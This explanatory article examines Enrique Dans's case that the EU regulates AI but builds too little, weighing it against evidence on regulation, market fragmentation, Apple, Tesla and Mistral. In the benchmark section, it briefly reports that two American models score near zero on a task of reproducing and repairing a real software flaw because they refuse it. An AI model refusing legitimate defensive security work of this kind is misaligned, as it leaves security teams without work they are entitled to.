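# Enrique Dans on Europe's competitiveness in AI against the United States and China

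## Who is Enrique Dans, and what is his case about Europe and AI?

Enrique Dans is a professor of innovation at IE University in Spain who writes frequently about technology. Since 2024, he has argued in newspaper columns and blog posts that the European Union (EU) regulates digital technology well but builds too little of it, so Europeans depend on American and Chinese suppliers for much of the technology they use, including AI.

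Dans has taught information systems at IE since 1990 and has been a full professor there since 2000, according to IE's *Enrique Dans* page. His CV also lists a doctorate in management from UCLA, with a dissertation on newspapers' move from paper to screen and on the measurable effects of IT in small and medium-sized firms. He has blogged daily since February 2003, first in Spanish and later also in English. In August 2025 he reported more than 10,000 visits a day to the blog and about 253,000 followers on X.

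Most of his writing on Europe appears in his weekly column in Invertia, the business section of the online newspaper El Español. He usually announces the column on the blog, as he did in July 2026 with *La nube también pasa la factura* (2026), about the electricity, water, land and public money that AI consumes. In English he wrote for Forbes from 2014 to 2021 and now writes for Fast Company. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, lists him as a senior fellow in technology policy on its *Enrique Dans* page.

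According to his CV, Dans sat on El Español's board from 2015 to 2020. He also lists himself, without dates, as a "Key Opinion Leader" at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. His academic publications deal mostly with online news, e-commerce and IT in business, and none of those he lists is a study of EU regulation or industrial policy. He makes his case about Europe in short columns with few figures.

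### The argument

Dans argues that European law protects citizens well, but that rules do not create companies. Europe has no global technology champions, runs on American cloud services and Asian hardware, and increasingly relies on AI models that others train and control. A region that does not build technology ends up using other people's on their terms. Europe therefore has to invest, take risks and build its own industrial capacity, he argues, and stop treating regulation as a substitute.

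The list of dependencies comes from *La nueva geopolítica tecnológica ya no va de Estados Unidos contra China* (2026). It is slightly overstated, because the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs. In *Los no alineados digitales* (2026), Dans compares regulation without industry to demanding healthy diets in a place with no supermarkets.

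Dans moves between a weak claim and a strong one without marking the change. The weak claim, in *La innovación y las lecciones de China e India* (April 2025), is that leadership in regulation produces no factories or products, which hardly anyone would dispute. In *Querida UE, no me protejas tanto* (2024), "Dear EU, don't protect me so much", he makes the much stronger claim that European rules stop companies from building. He argues that heavy regulation of a technology in its early stages can easily smother it, and offers as proof Europe's lower level of innovation in recent decades compared with the United States and China. The comparison shows a gap but can't show its cause, because the three regions also differ in capital, language and defence spending, among other things.

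Dans opens that same column by calling himself "un europeísta convencido", a convinced pro-European, then lists what Spain has gained since it joined in 1986: investment, the stability of the euro, more modern laws, and the discipline of answering to European institutions. He does not want to abolish the EU's rules either. In *Estados Unidos inventa, China copia… y Europa regula* (2024) he grants that EU regulation is "not necessarily bad" and that other countries tend to end up with something similar. In April 2025 he asked for simpler rules but also rejected the American model, in which he thinks anything goes.

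Dans wants stricter rules for social networks than the EU does, so he is not a general advocate of deregulation. Posts on his blog call on Europe to ban the networks' advertising model, and according to the headline of an interview by Durán (2026), *Enrique Dans*, he wants to ban the networks for the whole population.

He had also become more hopeful by October 2025. In 2024 he wrote largely as an annoyed customer, complaining that companies withhold their newest products from Europe. But in *Europa también puede crear inteligencia artificial* (2025) he pointed to companies such as the French model developer Mistral, and wrote that Europe had begun to create as well as legislate. Two weeks later, in *Europa quiere aplicar la inteligencia artificial, no solo regularla* (2025), he welcomed Apply AI, a billion-euro EU programme to bring AI into sectors such as health, energy and manufacturing.

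In 2026 Dans turned to technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to choose, run and replace critical technology without depending on one foreign supplier or government. In *Europa quiere soberanía tecnológica… pero sigue alquilando su futuro* (2026), he argues that dependence is now a security problem as well as an economic one. He wants Europe to reduce its critical vulnerabilities and gain more freedom to decide, but he doesn't ask for self-sufficiency, which he considers unrealistic and probably undesirable. In June, in *Europa 2031* (2026), he recommended that readers look at a scenario in which the United States and China divide up a dependent continent. He called it a slap in the face more than a prediction.

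His argument shifted most recently in July, when he suggested in *La oportunidad de Europa en inteligencia artificial* (2026) that Europe has been asking the wrong question. Europe may not be well placed to win the race for the largest models, which rewards capital and computing power. But companies also need software that fits a model into their processes, permissions and records, and he thinks Europe's strengths in industry and governance count for more there. This is in slight tension with his complaint about models trained and controlled abroad, since a European company with excellent software of this kind could still be renting an American model.

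### Three regions, three strategies

Dans described his view of Europe and its rivals in *Regula, que algo queda…* (roughly, "keep regulating, some of it will stick"), published on 27 March 2024.

Dans argues that the United States puts innovation ahead of almost everything else, and that American law tends to deal with harm after it has happened. He gives the example of Facebook, which he says might never have become a tool for manipulating elections or inciting genocide if it had started in Europe, but would not have grown as it did either.

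China began with cheap labour and moved into robotics and advanced engineering. Dans says its government runs the country like a gigantic corporation. The government also recognised the value of access to China's large market. It decides which foreign companies may enter and what they may launch, and it can demand, for example, that a certain share of their managers or capital be Chinese.

Dans thinks the EU's legal system is unfriendly to innovators because it tries to prevent harm in advance, and that a market divided by language, law and culture makes matters worse. With few innovators of its own, the EU turned to legislation. Foreign companies accept its rules because they want access to its 448 million inhabitants, who have high average purchasing power. Dans notes that China did something fairly similar. In June 2024 he described the obligations and occasional fines as the price of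 doing business in Europe, and asked what would happen if companies decided it was no longer worth paying.

The parallel with China is the most useful part of Dans's sketch, and it can go further than he takes it. Both powers use access to their customers to influence foreign firms, but they have asked for different things. China's conditions about local managers and local capital move know-how and ownership into Chinese hands. The EU's digital laws require privacy, fair dealing and safety, but don't require anyone to build anything in Europe. This supports his weak claim rather well, because the EU used its bargaining power to seek protection and got it.

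His image of China as a single corporation is less convincing. Dans cites DeepSeek as a result of the country's long-term national strategy, but the company grew out of a private hedge fund. In the March 2024 column, he also writes that the United States used unproven spying allegations as an excuse to restrict Huawei, and he praises the company's patents. The byline mentions his professorship but not his Huawei role.

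By 2026 Dans had revised his view of the United States and China. In March he wrote that the old account, in which America set the rules, Europe regulated sternly and China copied cheaply, no longer works. He argued that the United States has become an unpredictable partner, willing to use its legal reach over European companies and data, and that China can supply the world with huge numbers of batteries, solar panels and electric cars at costs Europe cannot match. In January he had called both countries technological empires that put their own strategic interests first. He said India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had understood this sooner than Europe, and were investing in their own infrastructure and spreading their alliances. His view of Europe has barely changed since 2024, and he still describes it as the region that regulates.

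### The rules he keeps naming

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data. It gives people the right to see and correct the data an organisation holds about them, and in many cases to have it deleted. It also applies to companies outside Europe that sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour there. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

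The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special obligations on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers because other businesses must go through them to reach customers. For instance, Google must not favour its own services in search results, and Apple must allow rival app stores on the iPhone. Dans finds the design clever because the rules bind only companies the European Commission designates, so the list can change with the market.

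The Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly covers content and the duties of online services towards their users. Platforms must let people report illegal material and explain decisions to remove posts. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as those to elections or children, and pay for independent audits.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to how risky a system's use is:

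- It bans a few uses outright, among them social scoring and manipulation that causes serious harm.
- High-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, require risk management, suitable data, documentation and human oversight.
- Chatbots and deepfakes carry a duty of disclosure, so that people know they are dealing with AI.
- Most other systems face almost no new obligations.

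Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group.

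The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including most high-risk duties, were originally due in August 2026, and the duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, has since postponed the high-risk duties. De la Serna (2026) reported in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that the postponed duties include protections against tools used in employment and migration.

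*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), published by Funcas, the research foundation of Spain's savings banks, accepts that the AI Act may impose short-term costs, particularly on smaller European firms. But it argues that applying the Act promptly would give European start-ups a stable home market in which to grow before foreign competitors fully adapt. The postponement means that nobody can check this forecast soon. If it is right, Dans usually draws too sharp a line between regulating and building. He comes close to conceding this in October 2025, when he writes that regulation should be a platform and not a wall.

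### The Brussels effect and market fragmentation

The Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012, is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe through companies that want access to its market. A company that has to redesign a product for Europe will often find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to maintain two. Once a foreign country's exporters already comply, its government has less reason to resist a similar law.

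Dans presents the Brussels effect as advice: if you can't lead in innovation, lead in rules. Bradford was describing something that markets do, largely without anyone in Brussels having to arrange it, whereas Dans treats it as a strategy that Europe chose to make up for industrial weakness. He thinks it has partly worked, in privacy and competition, and probably will in AI. He sees a risk that Europe will decide how technologies should behave while others develop them. The effect itself is also at risk. The Spanish edition of the Funcas paper, *Dependencia europea de la tecnología estadounidense* (2026), warns that announcing an ambitious framework and then delaying it could damage the EU's credibility and let other countries develop alternatives.

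Market fragmentation means the differences in law, language, capital markets and administration that make it hard for a company to grow across EU countries. A start-up in Madrid that wants customers in Germany and Poland must deal with two more languages, two more sets of employment and tax law and two more bureaucracies, while one in Texas can reach a far larger market in one language before it faces comparable barriers. Dans criticises this fragmentation and says Europe also scatters public money across too many local initiatives and small pilots with no continuation. Defenders of strong regulation agree with him that fragmented markets are a problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which wants to keep robust AI rules, names "siloed markets" among the real obstacles to European innovation.

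Fragmentation and over-regulation are different complaints, though, and addressing one can worsen the other. The usual remedy for 27 different national laws is another EU regulation, because it applies directly in every member state.

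## Do regulation and fragmented markets explain why Europe is behind?

Dans says Europe's rules and divided markets keep European companies from growing and cause American products to reach European customers late or incomplete.

### How the damage is supposed to happen

In his March 2024 column, Dans argues that companies face regulation first and the fragmented market second. Preventive law makes an inventor deal with dangers before having many customers, and a company that manages this at home then meets the divided market. Dans gives no example of a European company that failed in this way.

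In June 2024, Dans argued that foreign companies were becoming less willing to accept fines in order to sell in Europe, because markets were moving faster and European regulators tended to see a possible violation in anything new. A company could instead launch a new product everywhere else and keep selling Europeans the older version until customers elsewhere had tested the new one. He also found it perverse that regulators fine the most successful companies, whose products Europeans like best.

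In December 2024 Dans treated Europe's weak record on innovation as easy proof that over-regulation does harm. But in his March column he says the EU took up regulation because it lacked innovators, which undermines this proof. If weak industry leads to more rules, heavy regulation and weak innovation will appear together even where the rules do no harm.

### Apple's missing features

Apple gave Dans a good example five days before he published his June column. On 21 June 2024 the company announced that EU customers would not get three new features that autumn, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024). The features were iPhone Mirroring, improvements to screen sharing, and Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools for tasks such as summarising emails. Apple's stated reason was that the DMA's interoperability requirements, which oblige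 gatekeepers to let rival products work with their own, could force it to weaken privacy and security, DW reported.

Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones in October 2024, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 18.4 brings Apple Intelligence to EU iPhone owners*. Apple (2025) announced its arrival on iPhones and iPads in the EU on 1 April 2025, so Europeans waited about five months longer. The announcement did not mention the other two features.

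Even five months may overstate the loss. Until that April release the tools worked only in English. French, German, Italian and Spanish arrived on the same day as EU access, so someone who wanted the tools in German would have waited until April anyway. A blog post, *Apple Intelligence Available in EU*, gives this as a reason to doubt that regulation caused the wait at all.

Language can't be the whole explanation, though. ITdaily's *Apple Intelligence arrives in Europe for iPhone and iPad users* notes that Mac users in Europe had Apple Intelligence from October 2024. They spoke the same languages as iPhone and iPad users and lived under the same privacy law. But the DMA's gatekeeper rules cover Apple's iPhone and iPad software and not its Mac software, which suggests the DMA did matter.

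Dans is less accurate about the rule's purpose. He wrote that Europeans would get neutered products because their regulator wanted to stop them from hurting themselves. But the DMA is a competition law, and the dispute was about how far Apple must open its system to rivals. No regulator had found Apple Intelligence too dangerous for Europeans.

His forecast looks better in 2026. In June, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* that its new AI assistant would not come to EU iPhones and iPads with that year's software, because regulators had accepted none of its proposed solutions. Macs were again exempt. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that this time Apple gave no timeline. However, Chen (2026) reported in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that Chinese customers have to wait too. Yet China has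 a strong AI industry, so late access to American products does not have to mean a weak industry at home.

### Tesla and the evidence on safety

Dans complains even more about Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the company long sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD). In June 2024 he wrote that it could drive an American around without their touching the wheel or pedals, while a European had to apply force to the wheel every few minutes. By December he was calling a Tesla in Europe a punishment, because regulators kept making the company remove functions that drivers already used.

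European regulators now allow much more. In April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved a supervised version of FSD. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately, and they remain legally responsible. Nearly a dozen other countries have followed, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Member states vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and a rejection would cancel the national approvals. France, previously one of the main critics, has said it will vote in favour.

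The case fits Dans's description of preventive law well. RDW explains that a car maker in Europe needs approval before it sells, whereas in the United States it certifies its own vehicles and the authorities check afterwards. Dutch drivers got the system almost two years after Dans's June column, and most other Europeans still don't have it.

Regulators don't account for the whole delay. Tesla approached the Dutch regulator, RDW, only in late 2024, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), so RDW had no application to hold up when Dans wrote in June. The reviews also changed the product. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers can now set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%.

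Dans's claim about safety is much weaker than his claim about delay. In both columns he called FSD "infinitely" safer than human driving, and in June he added that there were statistics to prove it. Tesla publishes figures that show FSD as up to ten times safer, but Reuters found the comparisons invalid. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag, while the American rate it used for comparison includes much milder accidents. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many newer safety features.

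Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) describes other problems with Tesla's European research. The test cars had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted events such as hard braking and honking instead. It also compared its own professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving all kinds of Teslas. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the work for Reuters, and all said it provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Tesla claims only "equivalent or superior" safety in *Article 39*, its evidence for regulators.

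RDW has better evidence but draws a modest conclusion from it. It did more than 1,000 test runs itself and compared cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it, so older cars don't distort the comparison. RDW first called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but after a parliamentary debate in June 2026 it wrote "at least as safe" in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Neither statement compares the system with a person driving unaided.

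RDW also reported that Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven some 24 million kilometres without relevant incidents. This is reassuring, but the distance is too short to tell us much about deaths. Dutch roads see roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary driving would be expected to cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, sees no independent evidence that such systems add anything to the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It also notes that American authorities are investigating FSD for running red lights.

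### Did the gap come before the rules?

Apple and Tesla are American, so their difficulties can't explain why Europe has so few large technology companies of its own. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, argues that digital regulation can't explain it either, because the gap is older. Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) gives these shares of the world's spending on high-tech research and development:

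| | 2003 | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 22% | 18% |
| United States | 55% | 53% |

Europe had specialised in mid-tech industries such as cars. The GDPR began to apply only in 2018, and the AI Act came later still.

This is a good reply to anyone who blames those two laws, but Dans also blames a legal culture that long predates 2003. In June 2024 he traced the EU's rules to continental law, which has Roman and Napoleonic roots and which he says protects citizens first, even when this limits companies.

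Dans's older cause, the legal tradition, can't by itself explain why Europe fell behind. According to *La Constitución de la innovación* (Garicano, Holmström and Petit, 2025), Europe spent decades catching up with the United States in output per person, but by 2022 it had fallen back to the relative gap of 1970. The legal tradition was the same throughout. Dans could plausibly answer that caution does more harm in software than in cars, because software spreads quickly and an early lead is hard to overcome, but he would have to show it.

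Bruegel also points to China, where developers must train chatbots on government-approved information, obey strict content rules and keep up with frequent new decrees. Yet Bruegel puts their best models only two months behind the American ones. This shows that heavy regulation doesn't always prevent companies from competing in AI, but not that European rules are harmless, since China has one huge market and shields its companies from many foreign rivals.

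Bruegel thinks energy and finance may matter more. EU industrial electricity cost more than twice as much as China's in 2024. Between 2013 and 2024, private investment in AI came to $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in EU countries. But regulation may have caused part of this investment gap by deterring investors.

The United Kingdom is a rough test of whether EU rules explain the gap. It is outside the AI Act, it has common law rather than the continental law Dans describes, and its companies work in English from the start. It still has no independent AI developer on the level of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its best-known AI company, DeepMind, started in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014, years before the GDPR applied. This suggests that being outside EU rules isn't enough to produce a leading independent developer. But the UK kept the GDPR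 almost unchanged when it left the EU, and its companies must follow the AI Act when they sell in the EU, so the comparison can't show how much the rules hold companies back.

### The case that the rules hold companies back

Philip Meissner, a professor of strategy at ESCP Business School who founded the European Center for Digital Competitiveness, thinks regulation and fragmented markets hold Europe back a good deal. In ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), he says that Europe's progress, including Mistral's, is happening "despite the regulation and not because of it".

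Meissner worries more about how many companies use AI than about who builds the best models. Only about one in five EU businesses uses it, and he partly blames uncertainty about what the AI Act allows. He says that in many European companies the discussion begins with lawyers rather than engineers. A very large company can hire ten lawyers and carry on, but a small one can't, and small and medium-sized companies provide about two-thirds of private-sector jobs in the EU.

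This partly answers Bruegel's point about timing, because companies plan ahead and a law can put them off before it applies. The Silicon Continent blog post *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur with a tool that adapts lessons to each child, who decided to avoid Europe, believing the product would soon be illegal there. The Act would mostly treat such a tool as high-risk, which means permitted with conditions, and would ban only the feature that reads pupils' emotions. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it shows how uncertainty can keep a product that the law allows out of Europe.

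Bruegel itself has published evidence for this side. *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) cites Johnson's 2023 review of research, which found that the GDPR reduced investment in digital services, raised prices and left more data in the hands of the largest firms. The paper also supports Dans's December 2024 complaint that Europeans couldn't use many AI models. The 27 national data protection authorities interpreted the GDPR differently, which delayed several advanced models in the EU by nearly a year, about twice as long as Apple Intelligence was delayed.

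The rules do have costs, and Dans is right to complain about them. But nobody has shown that these costs explain most of a gap that was already wide in 2003. Meissner also blames energy prices. He says energy largely drives the cost of AI, and that it is hard to make a business case at twice the American price.

### How much does fragmentation cost?

Fragmentation caused the delay to AI models, because 27 authorities each interpreted the same European law in their own way. Companies could have complied more easily with a strict rule than with an unclear one.

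As a general explanation, fragmentation also fits the timing of Europe's economic weaknesses better than digital regulation does. Garicano and colleagues list reports on these weaknesses going back to the 1988 Cecchini report, which calculated the "cost of non-Europe". In 2010 Mario Monti warned of integration fatigue in the internal market, and in 2024 Enrico Letta still found the market very fragmented.

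In the best-known estimate, the International Monetary Fund calculated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services, compared with about 15% on goods traded between American states. Economists dispute what these numbers mean, because nobody charges such a tariff. The IMF inferred these rates from how much less countries trade with each other than within their own borders, so they reflect language, habit and a preference for local suppliers as well as barriers that governments create.

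The broad measure is the right one for Dans's argument, because he blames language and culture as well as law. But for the same reason, no reform would remove all of the problem he describes. An average for all services is also weak evidence about AI, since a company can sell access to a model across borders far more easily than it can open a bank or a law firm in another country.

### What the EU changed in 2026

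The European Commission responded to complaints like these in November 2025 with proposals to simplify its digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026. Besides postponing the duties for high-risk systems, it gives companies more time to label AI-generated content and expands regulatory sandboxes, in which they can test products under official supervision, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it also tightens some rules. It bans using AI to generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and it gives the EU's AI Office new powers to investigate and enforce.

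Bruegel had criticised the proposal in December 2025 for doing too little. The delay would allow time to write technical standards, without which developers don't know what the high-risk rules require. But the Commission also promised more guidance, on top of some two dozen guidelines and implementing acts that the AI Act had already triggered. Bruegel expected these documents to take years, to become binding in practice without lawmakers' control, and to be out of date by the time they appeared. It wanted a general right to experiment in sandboxes, as the start of a single European regime for AI.

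Three months later Bruegel published the opposite objection, that the Commission's plans would weaken people's protection against discrimination and automated dismissal with no clear economic gain. The two pieces differ on how much caution Europe needs, but neither supports a simple delay. Companies still have to prepare for the high-risk duties, and they will now be uncertain for longer about what those duties involve.

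## Can European companies such as Mistral compete?

In a hopeful column of October 2025, Dans argues that Europe can do more than watch others build AI. He concedes that Europe trails the United States and China by an enormous margin in scale and invested capital. But he thinks it matters that people now consider some European start-ups direct rivals of Google, Meta and OpenAI, and he gives four examples of promising companies.

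### Four companies and their openings

Black Forest Labs, a company from Freiburg, Germany, makes the Flux image-generation models. Its founding team had developed Stable Diffusion, an earlier and very popular image generator. Dans gives this company the most space because Adobe, Meta and Microsoft were already using its models in their products when it was about a year old and had fewer than fifty employees. It was also negotiating a funding round that could value it at $4 billion. The round closed in December 2025, raising $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion. This was less than the valuation Dans had reported, but it still made Black Forest Labs one of Europe's most valuable AI start-ups.

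Mistral, which three French researchers started in April 2023, develops language models. Dans calls it a great promise and mentions its record funding and its work with other European start-ups.

Axelera AI, a Dutch company, designs processors for computer vision in drones, cars and medicine. These chips run finished models inside a device, so they don't compete with the NVIDIA chips that most developers use to train large models. Dans includes Axelera because a company can sell hardware for a particular use without immediately needing worldwide scale.

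Corintis is Swiss, so it is outside the EU, but Dans counts it as European. It works on liquid cooling for chips, which turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Dans sees this cooling as critical infrastructure for AI and notes that Intel has taken an interest.

Dans finds it most interesting that these companies look for openings instead of copying their American or Chinese rivals. This describes Axelera and Corintis well, and Black Forest Labs fairly well. It fitted Mistral poorly in 2025, because the richest labs spend most of their money on language models. Dans describes Mistral's opening only vaguely, as a "collaborative approach".

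Dans cautions that Europe still lacks large established platforms and a fully integrated single market. He thinks money won't be enough unless Europe keeps its talent and writes rules that give companies certainty without restricting them too much. He also warns that the opportunity could disappear quickly.

We also can't judge how European start-ups usually fare from four promising companies. Mistral reports in an April 2026 policy paper that fewer than 10% of the world's unicorns (start-ups worth over $1 billion) are in the EU, and that a third of those have moved their headquarters abroad. More than half of all unicorns are American.

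### Mistral's money and computing power

Investors have become much keener on Mistral since Dans wrote. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The company calls this the largest equity round any European technology company has completed. The round nearly doubled Mistral's valuation, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026).

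It is still small by American standards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had raised ten times that number, in dollars, seven months earlier. The revenue figures below are annualised, meaning they extend a recent month's sales over a whole year.

| | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Funding round | €3 billion (September 2026) | $30 billion (February 2026) |
| Valuation in that round | over €21 billion | $380 billion |
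| Annualised revenue, February 2026 | over $400 million | $14 billion |

Developers that imitate the leading models worry less about the revenue gap than the funding gap only if they can train good models cheaply. Mistral is now spending heavily on computing power. It says it trained its newest flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 NVIDIA chips in its own European data centres. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 NVIDIA chips. It plans to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity in Europe by the end of 2027.

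### How good are its models?

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and the model's weights later that month. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. The company said Large 4 was competitive with the world's strongest open models and far better than any other open model from Europe or the United States.

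In independent tests, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Mistral's Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from four Chinese companies (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

Artificial Analysis then made its index harder. The new version combines nine tests of coding, office work, science and general ability, and 60% of it relies on private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. These scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and, for Large 4, from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page about the company's models:

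| Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |

Mistral's best model is therefore ten points behind Haiku, Anthropic's small and relatively cheap model. Large 4 also costs more per test task, at $2.06, than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs $1.27 and scores 55. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) also calls running costs the model's greatest weakness.

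*Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive said in October 2026 that the company would catch up with the American giants within months. Mistral has improved quickly, since its earlier Medium 3.5 scores only 5 on the same index. But Medium 3.5 is a smaller model, so some of the improvement comes from size, and Mistral can't make a similar increase in size again without much more computing power. The American labs are improving too, and have already released newer models than those in the table.

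Large 4 does much better in cybersecurity. In one test, a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Mistral reports a score of 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. The American models' low scores reflect their safety filters more than their skill. Large 4 is still useful to a security team that needs the work done, but American labs could remove much of this advantage by relaxing their filters for trusted customers.

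Older counts of models also put Europe far behind. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones. The number of models is a poor measure of their quality, but the 2026 scores show a similar order.

### American chips and investors

One objection is that these companies aren't very independent. Mistral trains on chips from NVIDIA, which also owns shares in it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that several American investment firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, own shares too, although Samsung of South Korea led the latest round and a European Commission fund was among the co-leaders. Salesforce's investment arm helped lead the Black Forest Labs round.

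The most dangerous of these ties is Mistral's dependence on new chips, because the US government can restrict their export and Mistral couldn't keep up for long without them. The other ties are less of a risk. A minority investor can't switch off a model, and the chips already in Mistral's data centres would keep working if relations with Washington broke down.

Mistral's customers are better protected than Mistral itself. The company says it runs its European service under European law and without other digital providers. Customers can also download Large 4 and keep using it whatever happens to Mistral. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

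But a company that only wants a model nobody can take away can download a Chinese one, and several of those score higher than Mistral's. Artificial Analysis lists a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, among the eleven that Mistral itself sells access to. Mistral's advantage over Chinese developers has to come from something other than offering downloadable models, such as customers' trust, European support staff or training data that covers every official EU language.

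### Can a specialist be enough?

Success in a niche may never give Europe a developer on the level of OpenAI or Anthropic. Even before Large 4, *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* described Mistral as a former direct competitor of OpenAI that had come to specialize in European digital sovereignty, and attributed the change to a lack of computing power and funding. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* also put the company far behind in language models, but said Mistral might find a market of its own.

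A specialist can still matter a great deal, as ASML does to the makers of advanced chips, who depend on it. Black Forest Labs' customers don't depend on it in the same way, because they could switch to an image model from Google or OpenAI. Every maker of powerful AI chips has to remove heat, so chipmakers might come to depend on Corintis if its cooling became hard to replace, but it is far from that position now.

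Mistral could also matter as a fallback. A European ministry that lost access to American models would need a model that could read its documents and answer questions about them, but it wouldn't have to be the best in the world. Having a fallback would also make threats to cut off access less effective. Mistral says it already works with the French Ministry of Defence and supports more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC.

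A fallback's value depends on what the leading models can do that it can't. If they only write slightly better reports, Europe loses little by using Large 4. But if they can do research or find software flaws that weaker models miss, Europe would lack the abilities it would most want in a crisis. The gap between 26 and 58 suggests that Europe shouldn't treat Large 4 as interchangeable with the leading models for difficult work.

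### What Mistral wants from the EU

Mistral's policy paper contains 22 proposals. Among them are these:

- A four-year work permit for AI specialists would be valid throughout the EU, with a decision within 15 working days.
- Company documents filed in one member state, such as board resolutions, would count automatically in all the others.
- New digital rules would apply only once the necessary standards and guidance were available.
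- Public bodies would favour European-controlled suppliers in strategic sectors, including AI, unless no suitable one existed.
- AI companies would pay a levy on their revenue into a fund for European culture, in return for protection from liability for training on material from the open web.

The paper supports Dans's complaint about fragmented markets with a company's own experience, which his columns lack. Mistral says it has faced administrative barriers that make a chief executive travel for basic paperwork, and that expanding from Berlin to Paris can feel harder than entering the whole American market. It also wants simpler digital rules, but says the EU can simplify them without giving up their goals.

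Mistral would benefit from many of its own proposals. The preference for European suppliers would put its largest competitors at a disadvantage in a public market that Mistral values at €2 trillion a year. Another proposal would require AI companies with annual revenue above €500 million to report the full environmental impact of their systems before they could win public contracts. Judging by its sales in February, Mistral was probably still below that threshold when it published the paper.

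The most doubtful proposal would require companies above a certain size that train models in the EU to use certified European computing infrastructure. Mistral sells such infrastructure, so it would gain customers. Other European start-ups could no longer choose American cloud providers, and might have to pay more to train their models or train them outside the EU.

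## What does Dans want Europe to invest in, and does the Draghi report agree?

Dans wants Europe to use AI in the industries it already has, keep sensitive public data under its own control, and back European companies in a few chosen fields. He explains this mainly in three columns published between October 2025 and April 2026, and doesn't say how much it would cost.

### Dans's programme

In October 2025, Dans welcomed Apply AI, an EU programme with a billion euros of public and private money. The Commission wants to give companies easier access to open models, encourage them to share industrial data, and make AI affordable for small firms. Dans thought Spain could benefit quickly in precision farming, energy management, logistics, tourism and public health care.

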